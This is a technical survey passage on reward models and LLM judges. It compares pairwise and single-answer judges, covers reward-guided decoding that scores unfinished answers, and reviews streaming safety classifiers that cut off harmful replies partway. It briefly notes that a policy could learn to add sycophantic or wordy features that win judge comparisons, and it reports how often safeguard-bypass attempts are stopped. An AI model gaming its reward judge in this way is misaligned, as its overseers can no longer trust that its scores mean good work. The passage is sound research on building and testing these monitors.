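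In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison, changing only how they turned the judge's feedback into a reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research answers, with eight answers per prompt, and varied how many times they repeated a knockout tournament.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
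|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from five single-grade methods | 8 | 42.79 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One knockout | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

Repeated knockouts produced the highest scores, but the results are erratic. Three knockouts scored best after one epoch but worst in the table after two epochs. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points may be noise. After two epochs, the best single-grade method scored the same as comparing all pairs. The same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, supplied the rewards and graded the final results, so part of the improvement could reflect that model's biases.

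Training through the first epoch took about 11 hours on average with single grades and 60 hours with one knockout, even though the knockout used fewer calls to the judge. Much of the difference is probably because the judge has to read at least two long answers for each comparison, and each round has to wait for the previous one.

### Single-answer judges trained on pairs

The alternative is to train the judge to grade single answers. Human grades are expensive, so PaTaRM and IRPM train such judges from preference pairs. The judge grades each answer in a pair several times, separately from the other, and the human preference determines which grades earn a reward.

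*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) rewards a judge's grade for the preferred answer if it is above the rejected answer's average grade, and a grade for the rejected answer if it is below the preferred answer's average. If the judge gives the preferred answer 8, 7 and 5 and the rejected answer 7, 6 and 5, the averages are 6.7 and 6, so the preferred answer's 8 and 7 and the rejected answer's 6 and 5 earn rewards. The reward is slightly larger when the margin exceeds two points. With a constant reward instead, the 8-billion-parameter judge's performance collapsed late in training. Before grading, PaTaRM's judge also writes extra criteria suited to each prompt and answer.

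For comparison, the team trained an ordinary scalar reward model on the same preference data. These results are for the 14-billion-parameter models. RM-Bench tests whether a critic notices subtle errors and ignores differences in style.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 81.9 | 73.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 89.9 | 70.9 |
| PaTaRM | 87.2 | 80.3 |

The scalar model was better on RewardBench but fell below the untrained model on RM-Bench. In best-of-8 sampling, PaTaRM did better than the matching scalar model in 18 of 20 comparisons across two model sizes, two generators and five measures. Policy training with PaTaRM raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 40.1 to 49.2. A policy trained with Skywork, a public scalar reward model, reached 46.7. Skywork has a different base model and training set, so this comparison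 can't show how much the single-answer training contributed.

IRPM begins with the Bradley-Terry rule. A written judge can give the same answer a different grade each time, so Song and colleagues collect $G$ grades for each answer. They then average the preference probability over every pairing of a grade $a_i$ for the chosen answer with a grade $b_j$ for the rejected one:

$$\hat P=\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(a_i-b_j)$$

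Using this probability directly as the reward made training collapse. The reward kept increasing as the gap between grades widened, even after the judge had ranked the answers correctly, and GRPO's normalization amplified the effect. The version that worked best gives each grade +1 or -1, depending on whether it falls on the correct side of the other answer's average. When annotators called an answer "much better," the grade has to clear that average by a point.

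Song and colleagues compared three 32-billion-parameter critics, one of them a pairwise judge, all trained on the same 21,000 pairs. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

| Critic | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.6 |
| Pairwise judge | 84.3 | 71.1 | 77.7 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

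A single-answer judge can nearly match a pairwise judge at choosing between two answers, the task the pairwise judge was trained for. With smaller judges and equal numbers of training samples, the pairwise judge was still ahead by 0.9 to 1.9 points. The main comparisons for PaTaRM and IRPM don't include a pairwise judge prompted for single grades. Including one would have measured the harm from the mismatch between training and use more directly.

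The case for IRPM is stronger on efficiency. For eight responses, it needs 8 calls, while the pairwise judge RRM uses 32 because it compares each response with four others. In a timing test with matched data and hardware, training the IRPM judge took 82 hours, against 60 for a pairwise judge, but policy training then took 47 hours instead of 108. A scalar model was faster still, taking 21 hours for judge training and 38 for policy training. Training Qwen2.5-7B with IRPM raised its accuracy on subsets of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 47.9% to 54.0%, or to 56.6% with four grades per answer. The 56.6% result beat RM-R1, a strong pairwise judge, with similar compute, though RM-R1 had different training data.

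Both methods compare grades only within a prompt, so the judge doesn't learn from the preference pairs that a 7 on one prompt should mean the same as a 7 on another. Bradley-Terry training has the same limitation. The written scoring guide may help keep grades consistent across prompts, but a developer who wants to filter a dataset at 7 still needs to check that threshold.

### When grades and comparisons disagree

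Pairwise judges often pick a winner when single grades show almost no difference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini grade pairs of answers on a ten-point scale and also choose between them repeatedly. The average grades differed by 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. The judges still picked winners, and on many questions with nearly equal grades the winner changed from one run to the next. This instability suggests that the forced choice was often close to arbitrary, whereas stable verdicts might have reflected real differences that the grades were too coarse to capture.

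Comparison can also amplify a judge's biases. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the losing answer in a pair and made it more assertive, wordier or more sycophantic. Although they told the judge to assess only how well the answers followed instructions, these changes reversed pairwise preferences more often than the order of single grades. Pairwise judges also tended not to call a tie when answers were designed to be equally good. Amplified bias is a particular concern in policy training, where a policy could learn to add whatever feature wins comparisons.

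Pairwise judging is often more accurate than single grading on ordinary answers. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that it did better on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, but worse on LLMBar, which includes adversarial examples. The paper also examined the judge's explanations for 100 of its pairwise mistakes and found that the judge had often correctly identified the flaws in the worse answer but chosen it anyway. PaTaRM also provides some evidence for comparison. Although its judge had learned to grade answers one at a time, showing both answers to the 14-billion-parameter version raised its RewardBench score from 87.2 to 89.7.

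The better form depends on the use. Filtering a dataset requires grades that are comparable across prompts, but choosing the best of several answers requires only a winner, so a pairwise judge can do it without converting its verdicts to scores. Hong and colleagues tested pairwise selection by running knockout tournaments among eight responses to each creative-writing prompt. A judge trained only on the correctness of its verdicts selected responses that beat a reference answer 55.6% of the time. The rate was 63.2% for a judge trained to imitate a copy of itself that could see the annotators' written reasons.

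## Reward models for finished answers used on unfinished ones

The reward models and judges described so far score complete answers. Some systems instead use a reward model to score an answer while the policy is still writing it. Best-of-n has to finish every candidate before it can reject one, whereas scoring a partial answer lets the system switch to a different continuation after a word or a sentence. But the reward model has usually been trained only on pairs of finished answers.

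### How reward-guided decoding works

A language model normally writes by computing a probability for every possible next token, choosing one and repeating. Reward-guided decoding adds a critic to this loop and leaves the policy's parameters alone. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, describe a simple version. At each step, the policy proposes its $k$ most probable next tokens. The system attaches each one to the text so far, and the reward model scores each extended prefix. A weighted sum then decides:

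$$s(v)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})+w\,r(x,y_{<t}v)$$

Here $v$ is a candidate token, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $w$ is the weight on the reward. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the reward model gives the extended prefixes scores of 0.2 and 1.0. With $w = 1.5$, the values of $s(v)$ are -0.06 and 0.30, so the system picks the less probable token. A variant samples from the candidates with probabilities proportional to $e^{s(v)}$.

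Khanov and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model, trained only on complete answers, picked the preferred answer in 74.6% of held-out pairs. Guidance raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, but the same reward model both guided the answers and scored them. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the guided answer as better or equally good in 64.33% of comparisons. Increasing the reward model's weight helped only up to a point, after which the average reward of the finished answers fell, so choosing prefixes the model scored highly didn't always lead to finished answers it scored highly.

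The method also takes a lot of compute. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted 128 runs of the policy and 5,120 runs of the reward model for a guided answer with 40 candidates per token. Best-of-20 needed 2,560 runs of the policy and 20 of the reward model.

### Why the training loss leaves prefix scores open

In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete answers can give a prefix any score. Their proof treats an answer's score as the sum of contributions from its tokens. Training constrains the total but not how it is divided among the tokens.

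| Contributions of the tokens | Score after 1 token | After 2 tokens | Finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10, -10, 3 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

All three have the same loss because it depends only on the last column. There is a free number here for every prefix, whereas the offset $c(x)$ discussed earlier was one free number per prompt.

Rashid and colleagues use the pattern in the second row as their example. Suppose every prefix scores 0 until the last token, when the answer receives its full score. Guided sampling multiplies each candidate's probability by $e^{wr}$, where $r$ is its score and $w$ is a weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a weight of 1 and two candidate tokens at 70% and 30%, scores of 0 and 2 would raise the second token to 76%. If both score 0, their probabilities don't change, so the policy generates almost the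 whole answer as if there were no critic.

The exception is the decision to stop. If ending the answer now would score 3 and every other candidate scores 0, a weight of 1 multiplies the odds of stopping by about 20. Subtracting 6 from the scores of all finished answers to this prompt would leave the training loss unchanged, but the original odds would then be divided by about 20 instead. In this extreme case, an arbitrary offset affects the answer's length.

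### What trained reward models do with prefixes

The theorem shows what the loss permits, but a trained network may behave very differently. The network uses the same parameters for finished and unfinished text, and half an answer already has a tone and some content. An insult in the first sentence will probably lower the score whether or not the answer is finished.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured how much of a reward model's ability to rank finished answers carries over to unfinished ones. They took pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, cut both to the same length and checked whether the reward model scored the prefix of the preferred answer higher. It did so in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. Even a perfect critic couldn't reach the 100% they treat as ideal, because five tokens rarely settle which answer will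 be better.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a much better result in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. On 50 prompts from the same dataset, the correlation between a reward model's scores for partial answers and its scores for the finished ones was 0.51 after one block of 32 tokens and 0.97 after three blocks. They call their critics process reward models, but the one in this test is an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences.

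The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Xie and colleagues test whether a reward model ranks two prefixes in the same order as a person ranks the finished answers. Quamar and colleagues compare a reward model's scores for prefixes with its own scores for finished answers, so a model that overrates polite openings could be perfectly consistent and still rank answers differently from people. The two tests also use different lengths. Answers in the second stop at 128 tokens, so a prefix of three full blocks is at least three-quarters of the answer.

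Quamar and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which measures how often two sets of scores put pairs in the same order. It was 0.42 after one block, which means the same order in 71% of pairs if there are no ties. For a rough calculation, suppose the score for a finished answer matches people's preferences 75% of the time, about the accuracy of the ARGS reward model, and the two sources of error are independent. The order of the prefixes would then match people's preferences in about 60% of pairs (0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.29). Xie and colleagues found about the same rate at 50 tokens, although the models differ.

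The correlation between partial and final scores may also overstate how useful the partial scores are for decoding. If it pools answers to different prompts, a prompt that raises both scores will increase the correlation without helping to choose between candidates for the same prompt. ARGS also compares prefixes that differ only in their last token, which neither test does.

Xie and colleagues found evidence that the scores reward models give to prefixes are not arbitrary. They asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, as stand-ins for people, which of two prefixes was better. Reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every prefix length. The judges often disagreed with the human labels for the finished answers, matching them in under 45% of pairs when the prefixes were 5 tokens long. Reward models seem to judge a prefix partly as a piece of text in its own right, which is reasonable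 but different from predicting how the answer will turn out.

A small human check by Rashid and colleagues gave less favorable results. Two people chose the more promising of two partial summaries. A reward model trained on full summaries agreed with them 50% of the time when the summaries were cut to a quarter of their length, 43% at half, 50% at three-quarters, and 80% when the summaries were whole. These figures are very uncertain because there were only ten examples at each length.

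Imperfect prefix scores can harm the finished answers, depending on the task and on how often the system uses the scores. Xie and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter policy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 54.0% of them without guidance and 45.5% with ARGS. With the same reward model, a search that compared longer chunks of text reached 57.5%. The two searches also differed in method, so chunk length may not explain the whole difference.

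The most favorable evidence for using an ordinary reward model on prefixes comes from AdaSearch, a method by Quamar and colleagues. It generates several candidates for each block of an answer and keeps the one the reward model scores highest before generating the next block. With 30 candidates for each of four blocks, it generates as many tokens as best-of-30. GPT-4.1 compared both methods' answers with unguided ones for harmlessness. Averaged over eight policies on HH-RLHF, AdaSearch won 75.4% of its comparisons and best-of-30 won 70.5%.

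The average rose to 76.9% when AdaSearch tried more candidates for early blocks and fell to 72.5% when it tried more for later ones. Early choices therefore seem to matter most, even though early scores predict the final score least well. Harmlessness probably suits this approach because the opening often settles whether the policy will refuse a dangerous request. (Stopping a harmful reply midway raises separate problems, covered in the next section.)

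### What a prefix score should mean

Training a critic to score unfinished answers requires labels for unfinished answers. People find it hard to compare these, and most preference datasets don't include such comparisons, so researchers derive the labels from finished answers. They disagree about how, partly because a good answer can have an unpromising start.

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the disagreement with two openings, A and B. The policy continues A into an answer worth 6 half the time and into one worth -6 otherwise. It always continues B into an answer worth 4.

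| Meaning of the prefix score | Opening A | Opening B | Preferred opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that its answer wins the comparison | 44% | 56% | B |
| Expected reward of its continuations | 0 | 4 | B |
| Reward of its best continuation | 6 | 4 | A |
| Token-level reward model | 6.0 | 4.0 | A |

The top row shows inherited preference labels, a method that Rashid and colleagues proposed in 2024 as PARGS. It cuts both answers in a training pair to the same length and treats the preferred answer's prefix as the better one. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that an answer that starts with the first prefix beats one that starts with the second. The 44% figure is based on the assumptions that the training data contain the policy's own continuations and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule. Under that rule, an answer worth 6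 beats one worth 4 in 88% of comparisons, and an answer worth -6 almost never does.

Inherited labels depend on which answers are in the dataset. In a counterexample from the 2025 work, the best answer shares its opening with two poor ones, and the dataset compares each of the three with a middling answer. The middling answer loses to the best answer but beats both poor ones. The shared opening therefore loses two of three comparisons, and the trained critic ranks it below the middling answer's opening.

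Xie and colleagues propose a stricter condition, score consistency. If one answer scores higher than another, its prefix of any given length must score at least as high as the other's. They prove that a critic with this property can guide a policy to the answer the critic scores highest. Taken literally, though, the condition forces some openings to tie. If one opening leads to both the best and the worst answer and another leads to an answer in between, each opening must score at least as high as the other. Their scores must therefore be equal, so the system can't use them to choose between the openings.

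Controlled decoding scores a prefix by the expected reward of its continuations:

$$V(x,y_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

A value function for the unguided policy predicts the average final score of the answers that policy would produce from a given prefix. To train one, a developer has the policy complete many prefixes, scores the finished answers with the ordinary reward model, and fits a critic to those scores by squared error. Each new policy requires new completions. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel introduced in 2023, also uses squared error, but Rashid and colleagues note that it trains on answers from a preference dataset. An ideally trained RAD critic would therefore predict the average final score of the dataset's answers that begin with the prefix.

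Rashid and colleagues object to expected reward because it depends on the policy that the method is trying to improve. Their 2025 alternative, FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best continuation. Trying every continuation is impossible, so training uses a local rule:

$$V(x,y_{1:i})=\max_{y_{i+1}}V(x,y_{1:i+1})$$

Under the rule, a prefix has the same value as its best one-token extension. Training alternates between the Bradley-Terry loss on finished answers and a squared penalty for breaking this rule. The critic also scores every possible next token in one run, which removes most of the extra computation in guided decoding.

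Scoring an unfinished answer by its best possible continuation can be too optimistic, because the unguided policy may almost never write that continuation. A bad opening can also often lead to a good answer if the next sentence retracts the opening, so many openings would score nearly the same.

Both definitions are limiting cases of the rule for the usual objective with a KL penalty. Li and colleagues derive the exact probabilities for the next piece of text under that objective, which amount to scoring a prefix by

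$$V_\beta(x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

When the penalty strength $\beta$ is very large, this approaches the expected reward. When it is very small, it approaches the reward of the best continuation the policy can write. Opening A scores 5.3 at a strength of 1, above B's 4, but only 3.0 at a strength of 5. The risky opening is therefore the better choice only if the critic can steer the policy strongly enough toward the answer worth 6.

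GenARM (Xu et al., 2024) changes the form of the reward model so that training on pairs of finished answers also determines the scores of prefixes. The reward model is a language model, and an answer's score is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, the scores of finished answers determine how each total divides among the tokens. Up to a constant for the prompt, a prefix's score is the logarithm of the sum of $e^r$ over all answers that begin with it, where $r$ is each answer's reward.

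The sum does not weight each continuation by how likely the policy is to write it. In the example, a third opening with 100 possible continuations, each worth only 2, would score 6.6, higher than both A and B.

CARDS, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps the ordinary reward model and changes which prefixes it scores. A language model's uncertainty about the next token tends to be low in the middle of a phrase and higher when a new one begins. CARDS therefore ends a segment when the policy's uncertainty passes a threshold, or after a maximum length such as 32 tokens. The reward model then scores the text up to that break. Li and colleagues use these scores to approximate the expected reward, and report that they track the score of the finished answer more closely than the alternatives they tested.

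After each segment, CARDS compares the score with a target that rises as the answer grows. It accepts any segment that reaches the target and sometimes accepts one that falls short. In the main experiments, a segment one point below the target had a 24% chance of acceptance. For one policy, the final target was 8.5 for every prompt. CARDS reduces the mismatch from scoring unfinished answers, but its targets treat a preference score as an absolute grade, even though the score's zero point is arbitrary.

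### How much the remedies help

Rashid and colleagues (2025) compared several methods and scored the results with a separate reward model for full answers. TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit post summaries.

| Method | Prefix score | Reward on TL;DR | Reward on HH-RLHF | Minutes for TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | None | 0.98 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | Reward model for full answers | 1.46 | 1.41 | 32 |
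| PARGS | Inherited labels | 1.56 | 1.63 | 31 |
| Controlled decoding | Expected reward | 1.15 | 1.24 | 29 |
| FaRMA | Best continuation | 2.05 | 1.80 | 5 |
| CARDS | Reward model at natural breaks | 1.73 | 1.92 | 17 |

The averages come from 100 prompts for TL;DR and 50 for HH-RLHF, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.19, so the difference between ARGS and PARGS may be due to chance. FaRMA's advantage over ARGS on summaries is more convincing. Controlled decoding did worse than ARGS on both datasets even though its prefix score, unlike ARGS's, has a clear meaning, which can happen if the trained critic estimates that score poorly.

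The 2024 experiments on PARGS also had mixed results. On summaries, its average reward was 2.06 when it always took the highest-scoring token, compared with 1.57 for ARGS. On HH-RLHF, the two tied at -0.97, and the small lead over ARGS when PARGS sampled tokens instead was not statistically significant. The PARGS reward model had also received an extra round of training, so the gain on summaries may not come entirely from the prefixes.

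Xie and colleagues provide stronger evidence about inherited labels. Their method, SP-PRM, also cuts preference pairs at random lengths, but it filters the resulting pairs of prefixes with a second reward model. It discards a pair if the second model's ranking contradicts the inherited label, and gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks with higher confidence. A pair ranked with 88% confidence counts almost twice as much as one ranked with 50%.

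The filtering was essential, because retraining the critic on unfinished answers did harm when the labels were poor. GPT-4 compared answers from 12 combinations of policy and search method with unguided answers. Without the filter, the retrained critic did worse than the original reward model in 11 of the 12. Under ARGS, for example, the 3-billion-parameter policy won or tied 56.3% of comparisons when guided by the original reward model, 46.0% when guided by the critic trained on unfiltered labels, and 57.0% when guided by the critic trained on filtered labels.

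The filtered critics ranked the preferred answer's prefix higher in only about 65% of pairs at 50 tokens, up from 60% before retraining. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable because the first 50 tokens don't determine how the answer will end. SP-PRM raised CARDS's win-or-tie rate from 62.3% to 66.3% with the smaller policy and from 65.7% to 67.3% with the larger one, so CARDS's scoring at natural breaks probably hadn't removed all of the mismatch.

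### Returning to whole answers

A developer might want one critic for both guided decoding and best-of-n. Xie and colleagues tested this by using the SP-PRM critic to choose among finished answers on HH-RLHF. The win-or-tie rates below again come from GPT-4's comparisons with unguided answers.

| Policy size and number of answers | Average reward, original critic | Average reward, SP-PRM | Win or tie, original critic | Win or tie, SP-PRM |
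|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, best of 16 | 3.03 | 2.89 | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| 3 billion, best of 64 | 3.26 | 3.04 | 71.7% | 77.7% |
| 8 billion, best of 16 | 3.26 | 3.11 | 67.3% | 71.3% |
| 8 billion, best of 64 | 3.50 | 3.24 | 70.3% | 75.0% |

Retraining on prefixes changed how the critic scored whole answers, but the evidence is mixed on whether it made the critic worse. The average reward fell in all four cases, while GPT-4's ratings improved in three. On TL;DR, both the reward and the overlap with reference summaries rose slightly in all four best-of-n tests.

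The mathematics results suggest that some of SP-PRM's benefit is unrelated to prefixes. In best-of-8 on GSM8K, the retrained critic raised the smaller policy's accuracy from 50.5% to 61.0%, although best-of-n never scores an unfinished answer. SP-PRM's training data for this task consisted of mathematics solutions, which probably helped the critic judge finished solutions too. This training may also explain much of the improvement in ARGS on these problems, from 45.5% to 52.5%, which was still below the 54.0% the policy achieved without guidance.

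## Safety classifiers for whole replies used to stop a reply midway

Chat services often show a reply while the model is still writing it. If a safety classifier waits for the whole reply, the service must either show the user unchecked text or hold everything back until the end. To avoid both, the service needs a verdict on each prefix, so that it can stop the reply partway. Many moderation models, however, were trained on labels for complete exchanges. As with reward models for finished answers, that training doesn't determine how they score unfinished ones. Errors also do more harm here than in guided decoding, because one false alarm ends a harmless reply, while a bad prefix score in guided decoding only steers the policy to another candidate.

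### Two questions about an unfinished reply

A classifier that reads a partial reply can judge either whether harm has already appeared or whether the reply will become harmful. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) call the first task boundary detection and the second forecasting.

Suppose a user asks about pesticide poisoning and gets a 200-token reply. The first 80 tokens describe symptoms and advise calling a doctor, and the rest explain how to poison someone. An annotator who reads the whole reply labels it harmful. A developer who copies that label to every prefix, to train a classifier to detect where the harm begins, creates 80 wrong labels, because the first 80 prefixes contain nothing harmful.

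Copied labels are noisy, but a classifier can still learn to forecast from them. If 5% of replies that begin with those 80 tokens turn harmful, copied labels would mark the opening as harmful in one reply in twenty, and a classifier trained on enough of them would learn the correct forecast of 5%. But safety datasets contain a much higher share of harmful replies than ordinary traffic does. If half the training replies with this opening turn harmful, the classifier learns 50% instead. Kavumba and colleagues warn that copied labels can even mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe.

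### Whole-reply classifiers on prefixes

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well classifiers trained on full responses can judge a response from its beginning. The researchers collected 41,944 responses from seven open-weight models and had a language model label as harmful those that complied with a malicious request. They fine-tuned five safety classifiers on prompts with full responses, then tested them on the first 10% of each response, the first 20%, and so on.

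The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a response raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPRC summarizes this tradeoff over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing would score about 0.036 here, because 3.6% of the test responses were harmful.

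Given the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85 to 95% of their full-response AUPRC. The best one, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama Guard 3, scored about 0.78 at that point and 0.885 on full responses. The prompt explains part of this result, since the other four classifiers reached 55 to 72% of their full-response AUPRC from the prompt alone. Refusals also tend to be obvious from the opening, which makes early classification easier.

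Mishra and colleagues chose each classifier's threshold on full responses and kept it for prefixes. This puts short prefixes at a disadvantage in the precision and recall results, though it doesn't affect AUPRC. For example, Llama Guard flagged almost every pair when it had no response to read. They note that their curves may therefore understate what a classifier trained for early decisions could achieve.

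A high AUPRC at 30% also doesn't guarantee that a classifier can monitor a whole reply. The experiment tests one prefix length at a time, whereas a monitor checks the same reply repeatedly and stops it at the first alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prefixes and its errors were independent, 100 checks would stop 63% of harmless replies. Errors on neighboring prefixes are closely related, so the real figure would be lower, but additional checks can only add false alarms. Mishra and colleagues did not run a monitor from start to finish, so they did not measure how many safe replies it would block.

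In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) simulated stopping replies midway. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on complete replies, then had them judge every prefix. The monitor stopped a reply after a set number of flags, and the team used validation data to choose that number, from one to ten.

| Training and use | Harmless replies passed, 1.5B model | Harmful replies caught, 1.5B model | Harmless replies passed, 7B model | Harmful replies caught, 7B model |
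|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and used on whole replies | 98.2% | 98.3% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Trained on whole replies, used on prefixes | 79.2% | 98.7% | 63.2% | 98.4% |
| Trained and used on prefixes | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.2% |

The damage came from false alarms. Used on prefixes, the 7-billion-parameter classifier caught more harmful replies than before but stopped 37% of the harmless ones. Its macro F1 fell from 92.75 to 78.60. (F1 combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the scores for harmful and harmless replies.)

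The classifier in the last row, the streaming content monitor, reached 97.45 with the same base model. To train it, the team had a language model identify the harmful sentences in each reply, then labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. They also trained it on the label for the whole reply. The monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average. The 1.5-billion-parameter models give a fairer comparison, because the ordinary 7-billion-parameter classifier was already weaker on whole replies. Even with the smaller models, training for prefixes removed nearly all the extra false alarms.

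### Classifiers designed for prefixes

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained Anthropic's output classifier to forecast. After every token, it predicts whether the full output will be harmful. The training loss copies the final label $y$ to all $T$ prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted probability of harm after $t$ tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most. The first term is the usual language-modeling loss, included to regularize training.

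One version of the classifier sets $p_t$ to the highest score so far instead of the latest one. This matches how the service uses the score, because the service can't undo a decision to stop. Suppose the score jumps to 0.9 at token 10 of a harmless 200-token reply and then drops. The jump adds to the loss at only one position if $p_t$ is the latest score, but at all 191 positions from token 10 onward if $p_t$ is the highest so far, so training discourages brief false alarms much more strongly. Sharma and colleagues found that using the highest score so far improved performance.

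Anthropic's system also screens prompts with an input classifier, so its results don't isolate the effect of training on prefixes. The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, it needs about 1% more compute than the model alone. A lightweight probe reads the model's internal activations and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

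Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, which forecasts harm without copying labels. Its training target for a prefix is the average harm score of 16 sampled continuations, a technique developers also use for step scorers. The pesticide opening would get a low target if most of its continuations were harmless.

The team tested StreamGuard on 813 harmful replies and counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version stopped 92.6% on time and missed 4.9% entirely. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a boundary detector of the same size, stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. On a separate set of harmless replies, their false-alarm rates were 4.5% and 4.6%. The two systems also have different base models and training data, so forecasting may not explain the difference. In 91% of the harmful replies, the first sentence was already unsafe, so the test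 gives little evidence about harm that develops later.

StreamGuard's results also depend on the definition of a prefix's risk and on which models write the continuations. Using the worst continuation instead of the average to define risk raised on-time stops to 95.1%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful replies on time when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, and 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. Like any value function, the forecast may not suit models other than those that wrote the continuations.

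SentGuard (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the reply at the end of each sentence. Its training set contains 62,000 full and partial conversations, with labels based on the evidence of harm so far. The service holds each sentence in a buffer until SentGuard has checked it, while the model writes the next one. A check takes 36 milliseconds, which is usually less time than the model needs to write a sentence, so only the last check adds a noticeable delay. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to an average reply of 16 short chunks.

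*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) gives a probability of harm after every token. Its training labels mark each token as coming before or after the onset of harm. In the pesticide reply, the first 80 tokens would count as safe and the rest as unsafe.

These labels alone were not enough. In the first training set, 97.8% of the harmful replies were harmful from their first token, so the classifier could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. The team tested for this with 332 pairs of replies. Each pair answered one prompt, with one reply turning harmful midway and the other staying safe. The classifier flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. On the harmful replies, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harmful text began.

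Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 new replies, in which every safe reply had a harmful counterpart. About half the harmful ones began with safe text. They averaged this copy's parameters with the original's, which raised macro F1 across six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms by 38%. Some of the gain may not carry over to other data, because the team partly based the new replies on the first model's errors on those same benchmarks. In an earlier round, averaging raised macro F1 by nearly five points compared with the retrained copy alone, but reduced the share of harm detected when it began midway from 72.6% to 47.6%.

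*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) introduces ToRA, a classifier that shares most of its computation with the model writing the reply. ToRA learns from the label for the finished reply and from labels at 128 randomly chosen positions within it. An existing streaming classifier finds where harm begins, and positions before that point count as safe.

| Classifier | Harmful replies stopped | False alarms | Delay or cost |
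|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, with input classifier | Over 95% of attempts to bypass safeguards, against 14% without classifiers | 0.38 percentage points more refusals on real traffic | 23.7% more compute |
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence | 4.5% of harmless replies | 2.4 to 9.5 ms per decision, across the classifiers tested |
| SentGuard | 90.5% within two sentences | 7.41% of harmless replies | 36 ms per reply at typical speeds |
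| HaloGuard 2.0 | 80.5% at any point | 14.3% of harmless replies | 0.37 ms per token with 64 simultaneous replies |
| ToRA | 83.6% at any point | Threshold set to allow 5% | Median of 5 tokens after onset; 3.5% more time per token |

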